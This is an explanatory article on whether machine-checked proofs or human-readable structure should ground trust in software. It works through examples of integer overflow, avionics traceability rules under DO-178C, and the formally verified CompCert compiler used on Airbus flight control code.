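# Should a proof of correctness replace human-readable structure as the basis for trusting AI systems?

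## What it means to trust a program by its structure or by a proof

Software verification establishes that a program does what its makers intend. Engineers do this in two broad ways. They trace each part of the program back to a description that people understand, or they prove, with a computer checking every step, that the program meets a precise statement of its task. When people write and read the program themselves, the two methods usually support each other. But when software rewrites a program for speed, an AI system writes it, or a training process sets the numbers inside a neural network, the person who must accept or reject the result may have a proof about something they cannot read, or may be able to read it but have no proof.

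### Source code, object code and what lies between

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C that names quantities and spells out steps. A processor cannot run that text, so a program called a compiler translates it into object code, a long series of very simple instructions such as "add these two numbers" or "jump back twelve places".

A plain compiler works more or less line by line, so a patient person could compare the source with the compiled program and say which instructions came from which line. Most compilers also optimize, meaning that they merge, reorder and delete work to make the program faster. The LLVM Project's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (2011), a post by the developers of a widely used compiler toolkit, gives the example of a loop that sets 10,000 numbers to zero, one after another. The optimizer replaces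 the loop with a single call that clears 40,000 bytes of memory, which has the same effect. C allows this under the "as-if" rule. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft for the C standards committee, explains that a program must behave as if the processor executed the written text, but need not operate that way.

Structural correspondence is a mapping that a person can inspect, from each part of an artifact to the part of a readable description that it implements. An artifact here is whatever someone has to accept or reject, whether a compiled program, AI-written code or a trained network. Avionics engineers call the mapping traceability, and for the most critical flight software they extend it to the object code. In the loop example, a coarse mapping remains, since one call implements one loop. After many rounds of optimization, a single instruction may implement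 several source lines at once or correspond to no particular line.

### Specifications and proofs

A specification is a precise statement of what an artifact must do, such as "return the average of a and b, rounded down". "Fast and easy to use" is too vague to be a specification. Testing checks the artifact against its specification on some inputs, while a formal proof covers all of them. The proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule, which ends in the claim that every behaviour of the artifact satisfies the specification. Verified correctness means that a machine has checked such a proof.

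The checking software is called a proof assistant, and well-known examples are Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle. A person or an AI system proposes the steps of a proof, and the assistant accepts or rejects each one. This suits proofs about programs, which tend to be very large and tedious. In *Proving a compiler*, a set of lecture slides, Leroy (2012) observes that computers are better than people at checking proofs that are large but shallow. He quotes the kind of line people write in proofs on paper, that the remaining 18 cases are similar, whereas a proof assistant has to check all 18.

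### Averaging two numbers

For example, a function might be specified to return the average of two unsigned 8-bit numbers (0 to 255), a and b, rounded down. Most programmers would write (a + b) / 2. Anyone who knows arithmetic can see the specification in that line, so the code's structure matches the specification about as closely as it could.

With 200 and 100, the sum is 300, which does not fit in 8 bits. The processor keeps only the remainder after subtracting 256, which is 44, and halving that gives 22 instead of the correct 150. The sum overflows for 32,640 of the 65,536 possible pairs, and each time, the answer is too low by exactly 128.

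Another way to write it is (a AND b) + ((a XOR b) shifted right by one). AND keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and XOR keeps those that are 1 in exactly one. Shifting right by one halves a number and drops any remainder.

| Step | Decimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| a | 200 | 11001000 |
| b | 100 | 01100100 |
| a AND b | 64 | 01000000 |
| a XOR b | 172 | 10101100 |
| (a XOR b) shifted right by one | 86 | 01010110 |
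| 64 + 86 | 150 | 10010110 |

Few people would recognize that formula as an average, but it is correct for every pair. One way to verify this is to check all 65,536 pairs against the specification, which takes a laptop well under a second but doesn't show why the formula works.

The other way to trust the formula is to prove it correct. In each binary position, the two digits add up to 0, 1 or 2. AND marks the positions that add up to 2, and XOR marks those that add up to 1, so a + b = 2 × (a AND b) + (a XOR b). Halving both sides and rounding down gives the formula. The result never exceeds the larger of the two inputs, so it always fits. This argument holds for numbers of any width, whereas testing every pair soon becomes impractical. Two 32-bit numbers form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and a machine testing a billion of them per second would need more than 580 years. The proof also makes the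 formula readable, at least to someone who has followed it, but proofs of larger programs seldom make those programs readable.

The answer 22 appears only where the arithmetic keeps 8 bits, because C widens such small numbers before adding them, as the programmer's blog post *Basic Ops #3* points out. At 32 bits, the problem arises in everyday code. Microsoft's *On finding the average of two unsigned integers without overflow* (2022), by the engineer Raymond Chen, shows the readable version returning zero as the average of 2,147,483,648 and itself, and lists the AND/XOR formula among the fixes. A commenter objected that the readable version is not really wrong, since callers hardly ever pass such large numbers, and Chen replied that the nasty bugs are in the corner cases. The commenter had a different specification in mind, which required the correct average of a and b only when their sum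 fits, and (a + b) / 2 can be proved correct against that specification.

Such bugs can go unnoticed for years. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reports finding the same averaging line in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*, in a binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it, but the bug went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch's own version was in Java's standard library for about nine years before the bug broke someone's program.

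The episode counts against readability, but it is also a problem for proof. Bentley's argument held for mathematical integers but not for machine integers. A proof assistant would have caught the error only if someone had first given it an accurate description of machine arithmetic.

### Undefined behaviour and refinement

In 2008 Bloch corrected the C fix he had suggested in his post, because a reader had pointed out that the result is undefined in C when the sum of two *signed* numbers overflows.

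Undefined behaviour is an operation after which the language permits any result. Examples include signed overflow and reading past the end of an array, but not unsigned overflow, which C guarantees will wrap around, as in the averaging example. The rule exists largely for speed, since checking every array access takes time. Svoboda describes it as a contract in which the programmer promises that undefined behaviour never occurs and the compiler may rely on that promise.

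Compilers rely on the assumption that signed arithmetic does not overflow. The LLVM Project's optimizer may replace the signed comparison "X+1 > X" with "true", because the comparison could fail only after an overflow. Programmers sometimes write this comparison to guard against overflow, and many compilers then delete it. A reviewer sees a safety check in the source that is missing from the object code, even though the compiler has broken no rule. According to Svoboda, such bugs often stay hidden at the lower optimization levels that programmers use during development, so many tests miss them.

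If compilers may change what a program does in these cases, the right test of a compiler is whether its output refines its input, not whether the two are equal. A second program refines a first when the first permits every behaviour of the second. *Alive2 Part 1*, in which Lopes and Regehr introduce a tool for checking optimizers, gives a small example. One function divides x by y. Another returns 8888 when y is zero and otherwise divides x by y. The second refines the first, because division by zero is undefined in the first and any result is therefore allowed, including 8888. The first does not refine the second, because an optimizer may make a program more defined but not less, and the first has no defined result when y is zero.

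The averaging example shows that correctness depends on what the artifact has to refine. The AND/XOR formula refines the specification, while (a + b) / 2 does not. But a compiler that receives the readable line as its source has to refine that line. Unsigned wrapping is defined, so the only permitted answer for 200 and 100 is 22, and a correct compiler has to preserve this bug rather than substitute the better formula. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, offers this kind of guarantee. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux, 2022) explains that if compilation succeeds and the C program runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour. The guarantee does not cover whether the C program was the right one to want.

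### Compiled code, AI-written code and trained networks

If code is compiled from readable source, people can review what the programmer wrote and intended it to do. The translation remains in doubt, but the source can conveniently serve as the specification for that translation.

Code that an AI system wrote or optimized may also be ordinary C or Python, but there may never have been a person who had its design in mind. The text is therefore weak evidence of what anyone intended, and the specification has to come from elsewhere. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) argues that the volume of generated work makes exhaustive manual inspection impractical, while its opacity makes it harder to reason about. As an example of this volume, Hickey (2026) describes in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* how he directed a handful of AI agents to produce a compiler, a small operating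 layer and a processor design in five weeks, including 22,679 lines of hardware description that no human wrote.

Trained networks have no source in this sense. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) defines a machine-learning model as a function whose parameters come from training data. People wrote the training program and can read it, but it describes how to adjust the parameters, not what the finished parameters compute. No line of text corresponds to any particular parameter, so researchers have to reconstruct any structural correspondence afterwards by studying the finished network. Specifications are scarce too, since nobody has a precise definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, for example, and proofs about networks usually concern narrower properties.

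### What should the decision rest on?

Some hold that a proof is enough to trust a program. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with Leroy's account of CompCert, looked forward to certifying critical software by machine-checked proof "instead of human audits". The best reason for this view is that a proof covers every input, including the 32,640 pairs that readers of (a + b) / 2 overlook, and the checker applies the same rules to every case. On this view, a proof establishes a program's behaviour directly, while readable structure is only indirect evidence of it.

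Shen similarly argues that understanding an AI model's internals is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it; doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) argues that regulators should make validation of outputs a central requirement, but should still have developers pay for explanations where the cost is reasonable. Both arguments support basing trust on something other than readable structure, but most of the evidence they would accept is testing, which is weaker than a proof.

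Others hold that people must be able to inspect the artifact, because a proof covers only what its specification states, and an artifact can meet the whole specification while also doing something nobody requested. *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007), a Boeing study for the US aviation regulator, makes a parallel point about testing. Checking which requirements the tests cover generally reveals missing functions but not extra ones, which are generally found by checking which parts of the program the tests exercised. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which reports on security software that AI agents wrote under machine-checked proof, adds an argument from responsibility. It relies on the proof to establish that code meets its specification, but still insists that engineers must be able to read and explain the code because they answer for it.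 Even Shen grants that interpretability helps when people have not fully specified what they are trusting a model to do.

There is also a case for inspecting the specification and the proof checker instead of the program, because human attention is scarce and a specification can stay small while the code grows. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) had an AI system write a program for bank transfers and did not read the code. Adding scheduled transfers took the program from 106 lines to 265, but the property he cared about most, that no transfer changes the total amount of money, stayed the same, and so did its proof. He acknowledges that this proof is about the specification, and that nothing proves the generated code refines it. Hickey relies on machine-checked proofs wherever his tools allow, and no human reviews them. For him, review means confirming that the checker accepted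 the proof and that the statement proved is the intended one.

This is closer to "a proof is enough" than it may sound, since *Technical Perspective* also called specification perhaps the biggest challenge. The disagreement is over how much human reading a specification needs before a proof against it gives any reason for trust. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), another project in which AI agents produced both code and specifications, put every specification through human and independent review and found defects, some in published standards. Farchi also found a defect in his AI-drafted contract for a transfer, which never required that the account losing the money belong to the user named as its owner. The proof still succeeded because the total stays the same whoever owns the account.

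## How avionics rules trace machine code back to source code

Civil aviation is one of the few fields whose rules require structural correspondence down to machine code. The main text is DO-178C, which regulators use to judge whether software may be used in aircraft. The US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published it in December 2011 as an update to DO-178B, from 1992. DO-178B stayed in use for years afterwards, and the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order from the US aviation regulator to its certification staff, covers both versions.

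### From the severity of a failure to the tests

A manufacturer first works out what could happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The worst outcome determines the software level, which determines how much evidence the regulator expects.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise | Duty to trace compiler-added code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition's separate effect on a decision (MC/DC) | Yes |
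| B | Hazardous | Every decision, both ways | No |
| C | Major | Every statement | No |
| D | Minor | No structural target | No |
| E | None | No structural target | No |

Engineers write high-level requirements and refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow these links in either direction to find requirements that have no code and code that has no requirement.

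Engineers write the tests from the requirements. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the program they exercise, which is called structural coverage. If some code never ran, either the tests were not thorough enough or the code serves no requirement, in which case the developer normally has to remove it. Coverage measures only how thorough the tests were. Rapita Systems, a company that sells coverage tools, points out that a test suite could reach 100% coverage even if every test failed.

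### Three tests or four for (A and B) or C

The criterion for Level A is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a true-or-false expression that controls what the program does next, such as (A and B) or C, and its conditions are the parts A, B and C. For this example, decision coverage needs only two tests, one that makes the whole expression true and one that makes it false. MC/DC requires a pair of tests for each condition, showing that changing that condition alone can change the result.

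Three conditions have eight combinations of values, and MC/DC needs at least four of them, for example these:

| Test | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | true | false | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 4 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The two tests in each pair give different results.

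Compilers usually translate such an expression into short-circuit code, which stops as soon as the result is certain. The processor checks A. If A is true, it checks B, and if B is also true, the expression is true whatever C is. If A or B is false, the processor checks C. The object code therefore has three branch instructions, and tests 1, 2 and 3 together send each one both ways. A tool that measures branch coverage of the object code would report 100% without test 4.

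Test 4 can catch an error that the other three miss, though. Suppose the requirement was just "A or C" and a programmer added B by mistake. Tests 1, 2 and 3 would still pass, because the program goes wrong only when A is true and both B and C are false. Every set of tests that satisfies MC/DC includes that combination.

Some applicants had proposed meeting the MC/DC requirement with object-code coverage, and a discussion paper clarifying DO-178B suggested that this would work for short-circuit code. Chilenski and Kurtz tested this by planting small faults in logical expressions, such as an "and" in place of an "or". For the families of three-condition expressions that include (A and B) or C, every four-test MC/DC set caught every fault, but only 66% of the four-test sets chosen for branch coverage did. The gap is modest, since the branch-coverage sets still caught 95% of the faults overall.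 It grows with the length of the expression, with branch coverage catching 96% of faults across all three-condition expressions and 93% across those with four conditions. The scoring probably favoured MC/DC somewhat, because a fault also counted as caught if it stopped the tests from meeting their own coverage criterion, and MC/DC is the stricter criterion.

Full coverage of the source code does not guarantee full coverage of the object code either. LDRA's *The significance of Object Code Verification*, a briefing from another tool vendor, describes a short C function with one loop whose condition joins two comparisons with "or". A single call covers all of the source but leaves some of the object code unexecuted, even with compiler optimization switched off. LDRA needed three more calls to run the rest.

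### Finding and checking what the compiler added

DO-178C lets developers measure coverage on source code or object code. Whichever they choose, if a compiler, linker or other tool generates code that they cannot trace directly to source statements, paragraph 6.4.4.2b requires them at Level A to verify that this code is correct.

DO-178B stated the duty only in its body text, not in the annex tables that list the objectives. According to Morton's *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*, parts of the industry resisted doing the work, so DO-178C made it explicit as objective 9 of Table A-7. A note in DO-178C describes untraceable code as having branches or side effects "not immediately apparent at the Source Code level".

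Morton gives the example of a check that a compiler inserts to stop a program from reading past the end of an array. The check does not appear in the source code, so the rule requires the developer to find it and confirm, by review, analysis or test, that it compares the right index with the right limits. The developer does not have to trigger the check, and ideally nobody could, because the design would already keep the index in range. A requirement for complete object-code coverage would then be impossible to meet.

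According to Rapita Systems, neither DO-178C nor DO-248C, its companion volume of clarifications, gives specific guidance on how to verify code that the compiler adds. The company advises writing requirements for the added code and then testing or analysing it against them. Engineers can then trace this code to requirements and tests, as they do with the code that programmers wrote.

### Why only Level A?

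The paragraph gives no reason for stopping at Level A. The most likely reason is the effort involved, since reading object code is slow and the standard is generally stricter where a failure could do more harm.

At the lower levels, trust in the compiler comes from testing the finished product. Verified Systems International's *RTT-STO Product Whitepaper* (2016) quotes the clause that makes a compiler acceptable for a product once that product has been successfully verified. This is reasonable for translation errors that change a tested behaviour, because they will make a test fail. But at Levels B and C nobody has to look for branches that the compiler added, and some of them may enter service without ever having run. Even if people have reviewed the source code closely, the rules do not require anyone to check that the machine code corresponds to it.

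Chilenski and Kurtz argued for extending the duty to Levels B and C for object-oriented programs, because compilers add much more code to them. One of their examples is Java's "finally" block, which must run however a routine ends. The programmer writes the block once, but in one compilation they examined, the compiler had made a separate copy for each way out of the routine and added some code that could never run. Someone reading the source cannot tell whether every exit got its copy. Chilenski and Kurtz proposed either measuring coverage on both source and object code or measuring it on the object code and tracing that back to the source.

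DO-178C, published four years later, kept the limit at Level A. The European space standard also requires extra analysis only for its highest category, A. LDRA's *Source code to object code traceability* quotes the standard's rule that suppliers of category A software must perform additional coverage analysis on the object code if they cannot verify its traceability to the source code.

### Studying the compiler or examining the whole program

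Developers must find the code a compiler adds before they can verify it. CAST-12, a December 2002 position paper by the Certification Authorities Software Team, an international group of regulators, describes how to do this. In one method, reviewers compare the program's complete source code with its assembly listing, a readable version of the object code with one line per instruction, and mark anything the source did not call for. The regulator then examines their results and some representative passages. In another method, which takes less work, the developer instead builds and analyses a sample application made of typical language constructs.

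CAST-12 is no longer in force and was never binding. According to the FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* page, the group's papers were neither policy nor guidance, the group has been inactive since October 2016, and the site no longer links to its past papers. DO-248C still describes CAST-12's methods and adds that developers should agree on their choice of samples with the certification authority.

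Rapita Systems compares the effort the two methods require. Studying a compiler in advance takes a great deal of work, but later projects can reuse the results if they keep the same compiler, options and coding rules. Examining the final build may take less work the first time, but it has to be repeated after any change to the source or the options, and it tends to reveal problems late in the project. The company also suggests combining the two, with an early study of the constructs most likely to cause trouble and a full examination of the build at the end.

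AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) is a thorough example of studying the compiler. AdaCore makes a compiler for Ada, a language common in avionics. It went through the Ada reference manual and wrote a code sample for each feature that the coding rules allowed. Of the 344 samples, 11 combined several features. The analysts compiled the samples and read the assembly code, looking especially for unexpected jumps and calls. Wherever they found untraceable code, they wrote requirements for it, tested it and checked which instructions the tests had run. This led to 48 additional verifications, which found no incorrect code.

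One sample contains a single operation, A mod B, which gives the remainder after division. The compiler turned it into 22 instructions, including four conditional branches. Some of these instructions handle B = −1, where dividing the smallest representable integer would overflow, and others adjust the result when A and B have different signs. A test with two positive numbers fully covers the source line but executes only half of the instructions.

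AdaCore called object code directly traceable if its structure was equivalent to that of the source, so that coverage of the source was enough to assess coverage of the object code. This correspondence is looser than "traceable" might suggest. One sample adds two numbers to a running total inside a pair of nested loops. Both loops remain in the object code, but the compiler, on a mild optimization setting, has replaced the inner loop's repeated additions with one multiplication before the loops begin, so the inner loop now only counts. A reviewer can still match each loop to its source, but the inner loop's arithmetic no longer happens where the source puts it.

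The results hold only for one version of the compiler with one set of options. Morton notes that developers often use this as an argument against updating a compiler, even when there are good reasons to do so. Studying samples also assumes that the compiler translates a construct the same way wherever it appears. AdaCore's 11 combined samples raised no new problems, but that is a small number. The study also found that the compiler handles case statements and array initialization differently depending on the values involved.

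A tool that compares the whole program with its source does not depend on that assumption. In *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) describe one they developed for an Airbus avionic control system, and report that certification authorities accepted the associated workflow for Level A. Verified Systems International, which sells the tool, says it runs four analyses. It compares the branches in the source with those in the object code, and looks for hidden calls to library functions, such as those a compiler may use to divide 64-bit numbers on a 32-bit processor. It also checks that the memory set aside for each variable matches the size declared in the source, and traces every instruction that writes to memory back to a piece of source code.

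Tracing these writes can catch a faulty instruction that also overwrites an unrelated part of memory. Tests would probably miss this error because they normally check the values that should change. According to Verified Systems International, the tool proves more than 90% of memory accesses correct on typical projects, so most of the structural correspondence rests on automated proof. The tool reports a failure whenever it cannot prove an access correct, and engineers examine those cases by hand.

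### Airbus's library of known patterns

Airbus made tracing easier by restricting what the compiler could do. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, 2011) describes Airbus's practice for fly-by-wire software, which passes the pilots' commands to the aircraft's controls electronically. This software is Level A because a failure in it puts the whole flight at risk.

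Engineers specify the software as diagrams in SCADE, a graphical language. The diagrams consist mostly of symbols from a fixed library, such as mathematical operations, filters and delays. Airbus developed its own code generator to translate the diagrams into C. The generator has passed tool qualification, the process by which an aviation authority lets developers use a tool's output without verifying it separately.

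Airbus bought its C compiler from a supplier, and its engineers did not know how it worked internally. Because a compiler can introduce errors into a program, qualifying one takes planning, documentation and testing comparable to those for the flight software itself, which was not feasible without that knowledge. Airbus therefore had to verify the compiler's output, but verifying all of it directly would have been far too slow and expensive.

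The solution was to switch off the compiler's optimizations and limit those of the code generator. The compiler then translates each symbol into one of a few predictable instruction patterns. A symbol that adds two numbers, for example, becomes four instructions, which load the first number from memory, load the second, add them and store the result. The procedure has four steps:

1. Engineers list the patterns that the compiler can produce for each symbol.
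2. They test each pattern once, with MC/DC coverage.
3. After compilation, an automatic check compares every instance of a symbol with the tested patterns for that symbol.
4. The team runs the complete program on the actual flight computer to test how the parts work together.

The generated program is a sequence of tested patterns, so the library's test coverage applies to the whole program. The testing effort in step 2 therefore depends on the library's size and hardly at all on the program's. This matters because, according to Bedin França and colleagues, a team may have to code and verify a million-line program within a few days, with little or no time for manual work.

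Predictable patterns also help with timing. Flight control software needs a proved upper bound on its running time, called the worst-case execution time. The tool that computes this bound sometimes needs hints about loops or the values in registers, the processor's small, fast storage slots. Because the patterns are known in advance, a program can insert the hints automatically.

The procedure also avoids a problem with ordinary unit tests. LDRA warns that a compiler may translate a function differently in a test harness than in the complete system, and that defensive code present during unit testing may disappear from the final program. Airbus compares the patterns in the program that will fly with those it tested.

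The main drawback is slower code, which Airbus in effect accepted to keep the machine code simple enough to match against a list. Symbols often use one another's results, and the unoptimized program stores each result in memory and then loads it again for the next symbol. An optimizing compiler could often keep the numbers in registers and leave just the addition. The fixed patterns are also hard to abandon later, because the unit tests, the coverage argument and the timing hints all depend on them. A follow-up paper from 2012, *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, still describes unoptimized code as the current practice.

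### Correct tracing from a wrong requirement

If the tracing is complete, the certifier knows that every part of the program is there because a requirement called for it, or because a tool added it and someone checked the addition. The certifier also knows that test coverage measured on the source code applies to the machine code. When the evidence comes from samples, both conclusions depend on how well the samples represent the program.

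Tracing cannot show that the requirements are right. Engineers can faithfully implement a wrong requirement, derive tests from it and link everything without a gap. The mistake has to be found another way, for instance when someone who knows the aircraft reads the requirement.

One requirement in AdaCore's study contains a small, harmless sign error. It covers the mod operation for a positive x and a y below −1, and gives x mod y as y − (x mod −y). For x = 83 and y = −13, that formula gives −13 − 5, which is −18. The correct answer is −8, which the test expects and the compiled code returns, so the test passed. The tests together ran every instruction, and the study concluded that the code "corresponds to its requirements" despite the error.

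## Accepting optimized code from a formally verified compiler

Airbus switched off its compiler's optimizations so that engineers could match the machine code against a list of tested patterns. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. If the compiler provably never makes a program do something its source forbids, the machine code no longer has to resemble the source, and engineers can turn the optimizations back on. The certifier then relies on a theorem about the compiler instead of inspecting its output, so the exact content of the theorem is important.

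### Twenty passes from C to machine code

A compiler that went from C to machine code in one step would be very hard to reason about. CompCert makes 20 passes over the program, each with a narrow job, and uses 11 intermediate languages that look less and less like C and more and more like assembly. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, group the passes into four phases:

| Phase | What happens | Covered by the proof? |
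|---|---|---|
| Parsing | An ordinary preprocessor prepares the text, and CompCert turns it into a tree and checks the types | Only the parser |
| Front end | CompCert fixes the order in which expressions run and spells out type conversions and address calculations | Yes |
| Back end | Twelve passes optimize the program, assign values to registers and produce assembly code | Yes |
| Assembling | An ordinary assembler and linker produce the executable file | No |

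CompCert's optimizations are fairly modest. It evaluates calculations whose inputs are known at compile time, reuses results instead of computing them twice, deletes calculations whose results are never used, and keeps values in registers where it can. In 2018 it still did not restructure loops or reorder instructions to suit the processor.

To prove anything about a translation, the developers first had to define precisely what programs mean in each language, from C down to assembly. They did this with rules for how a program's state changes in a single step. In assembly, the state is the contents of the registers and memory, and each step executes one instruction. In C, the state includes memory, the current place in the program, the variables and the function calls that have not yet returned. Some steps produce an observable event, such as a call to the operating system or an access to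 "volatile" memory, which may be wired to a hardware device. Arithmetic and ordinary memory accesses are not observable.

Applying the rules repeatedly from the program's first state gives a behaviour, which records all the observable events in order and whether the program finishes, hits a run-time error or runs forever.

The proof for a single pass, called a simulation, defines when a state of the input program matches a state of the output program. After the pass that assigns registers, for instance, a state in which the variable x holds 7 might match one in which register 3 holds 7. The developers prove that the two programs start in matching states, and that whenever one takes a step, the other can reach a matching state while producing the same events. One step may correspond to several steps in the other program, or to none if the optimizer deleted an instruction. The two complete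 runs therefore produce the same events.

Leroy and colleagues count 15 of these simulations, one for each pass of the front end and back end. The results chain together, because if a second program refines a first and a third refines the second, the third also refines the first. The whole proof is about 100,000 lines of Coq and took six person-years.

The matching of states is a kind of structural correspondence, since it fixes where each source value is stored in the compiled program. But the developers stated the matching once, for all programs, and the proof assistant checked it in that general form. Someone deciding whether to accept a particular flight program never looks at the matching for that program.

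### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem that comes out of the chain is called semantic preservation. Suppose CompCert turns a source program S into compiled code C without reporting an error. Then for every observable behaviour c of C, there is an allowed behaviour s of S such that either

- c is identical to s, or
- s runs into undefined behaviour, and c has something more defined in its place.

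CompCert's correctness theorem covers only programs that it compiles without reporting an error. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only experience can show whether CompCert accepts the programs people need to compile.

The theorem guarantees *an* allowed behaviour because C often allows several. Leroy and colleagues give the example of a program that adds the results of two functions, f and g, where f also prints "f" and g prints "g". C does not specify which function runs first, so both "fg" and "gf" are correct outputs. CompCert calls g first, so the compiled program always prints "gf", which is correct even if the programmer expected "fg".

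The second case, undefined behaviour, is more serious. For example, a program might declare a two-element array, t[0] and t[1], write the number 1 to t[2], and return. The formal rules for C treat the write as a run-time error, but the compiled code does not check array limits. If the write lands in unused memory, the program ends normally. If t[2] happens to hold the return address, the program jumps to address 1, with unpredictable results. The optimizer may also delete the write because nothing reads the array afterwards. The theorem permits all of these outcomes.

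So the guarantee is worth little unless someone also shows that the source is free of undefined behaviour. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, do this with Astrée, which analyses C source code without running it. Astrée covers every state the program could reach and usually some it could not. It can therefore raise false alarms, but if it raises no alarms, the program has no run-time errors of the kinds it checks for. The analysis works best on the restricted C that engineers write for safety-critical systems, which typically avoids recursion and does not request memory while running.

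The theorem also does not cover running time or memory use. This is unavoidable in a way, because a useful optimizer must be able to remove arithmetic and memory accesses, which it can do only if they do not count as behaviour. Engineers have to establish limits on both separately, by analysing the finished machine code.

In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy says that the theorem lets safety properties proved on the source code carry over to the compiled code. If a proof shows that a C program never sends a certain command to an actuator, nobody has to prove it again for the assembly code. In a later talk, *Formally Verifying a Compiler* (2016), he describes verification as exchanging trust in a large implementation for trust in its specification. CompCert's specification is itself rather complex, as it includes the rules for C and for each processor's assembly language.

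### How much speed Airbus recovered

Airbus tried CompCert on flight control software to find out how much the ban on optimization was slowing its code. Bedin França and colleagues compiled about 2,500 files from a prototype that closely resembled a real flight control program, using CompCert and three settings of Airbus's ordinary compiler. A separate tool then computed worst-case execution times. The figures below are changes relative to the ordinary compiler with its optimizations off, the setting Airbus used.

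| Compiler and setting | Code size | Cache reads | Cache writes | Worst-case execution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | −25.7% | −76.4% | −65.1% | −12.0% |
| Ordinary, optimized except for register allocation | +0.8% | +19.9% | +23.4% | −0.5% |
| Ordinary, fully optimized | −38.2% | −81.8% | −76.6% | −18.4% |

The middle row shows where the gain comes from. Without better use of registers, all the other optimizations together saved only 0.5%. Better use of registers removes the loads and stores between symbols, as in the four-instruction addition:

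| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| lfd f3, 8(r1) | Load the first number |
| lfd f4, 16(r1) | Load the second number |
| fadd f5, f4, f3 | Add them |
| stfd f5, 24(r1) | Store the sum |

If enough registers are free, CompCert leaves all three numbers in them, and only the fadd instruction remains.

CompCert saved 12.0% of the time, about two-thirds of the 18.4% saved by the fully optimized compiler. The comparison was slightly unfair to CompCert, because the other compiler used a shortcut for addressing memory that CompCert also supported but Airbus did not use in the test. Airbus could not simply have chosen the larger saving, because it had no practical way to verify the output of a fully optimizing compiler whose inner workings it did not know. Without CompCert, it would realistically have saved no time.

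*Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* describes a second, larger experiment on about 3,600 files, which were functionally equivalent to a whole flight control program and built from a library of 145 symbols. Worst-case execution time fell by 10.6% on average per task, and the code shrank by 13.8%. The two experiments used different programs and different versions of CompCert, so the smaller reductions in the second don't mean that the compiler got worse. Part of the difference may be because the second experiment also marked the symbols' inputs and outputs, which forces the compiler to keep some values it might otherwise have optimized away.

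The gains varied considerably from the average across files, each of which corresponds to one sheet of the graphical specification. The slowest sheets gained only 3.8%, because many of them spend most of their time exchanging data with hardware, which no compiler can speed up. The sheets with the least code gained 2.0%, and a few became slower because CompCert added longer instruction sequences at the start and end of a function. In some cases the ordinary compiler picked better instructions even with its optimizations off.

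Outside avionics, choosing CompCert for its proof means accepting slower code than the optimized code from GCC, a widely used free compiler. On a set of test programs for PowerPC and ARM processors, Leroy and colleagues found that CompCert's code ran at least twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code, but about 10% slower than GCC's code at its first optimization level and 20% slower than at its third.

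### Annotations that survive optimization

Airbus's test coverage and its timing hints both depended on the fixed patterns. Optimized code has none, so both needed a replacement.

CompCert lets programmers annotate C code by adding a line such as `__builtin_annot("x is %1 and y is %2", x, y)` anywhere in it. CompCert's formal rules treat this line as if it printed the text and the current values of x and y. The compiler generates no machine instructions for the line, only a comment in the assembly listing that gives the location of each variable, for instance that x is in register 7 and y is in memory 16 bytes past a known address.

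Because the pretend printing is an observable event, semantic preservation applies to it. The compiled program must reach the annotations in the same order as the source program, with the same values in the listed locations. This required adding annotations to the list of observable behaviours, but no new kind of proof.

One use is for timing. Suppose a symbol looks up a number in a table, and the timing tool cannot work out which entries the program might read. Without a hint, it has to assume the access could go anywhere in memory, which makes the computed bound far too high. Airbus's earlier method attached the hint at a fixed distance from the start of the pattern, 20 bytes in one example. CompCert can compile two uses of the same symbol to different instructions, since the second may reuse results from the first. In the second Airbus paper's example, the annotation still gave the correct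 register both times, and a simple script could pass this information to the timing tool.

If the annotation gives the table index a range of 0 to 9, CompCert proves that the named register holds the index, but not that the index is within that range. The range remains the programmer's claim and needs its own evidence.

The other use is closer to traceability. Engineers can put an annotation at the start of each symbol to record its inputs and another at the end to record its results. Semantic preservation then guarantees that the compiled program enters and leaves the symbols in the same order as the source, with the same values. Without the annotations, the theorem would cover only system calls and volatile memory accesses, and the optimizer could merge or reorder symbols between them. Bedin França and colleagues suggested testing one compiled pattern for each symbol and relying on the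 proof to extend the result to the others. In 2012 Airbus was still discussing whether this would be acceptable.

With annotations, the proof establishes part of the structural correspondence, so nobody has to inspect that part. People choose the points where source and object code must correspond, and the theorem guarantees that they do. The purpose of the instructions between two annotations remains as obscure as before. A reviewer who wants more correspondence can add more annotations, but each one limits what the optimizer may remove.

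Airbus may have been able to keep ordinary tracing. According to the second paper, the traditional analysis was "still feasible with CompCert" because the optimizations removed calculations without changing the branching structure much. A reviewer could still match each branch in the object code to a decision in the source, and the coverage argument mainly depends on this matching.

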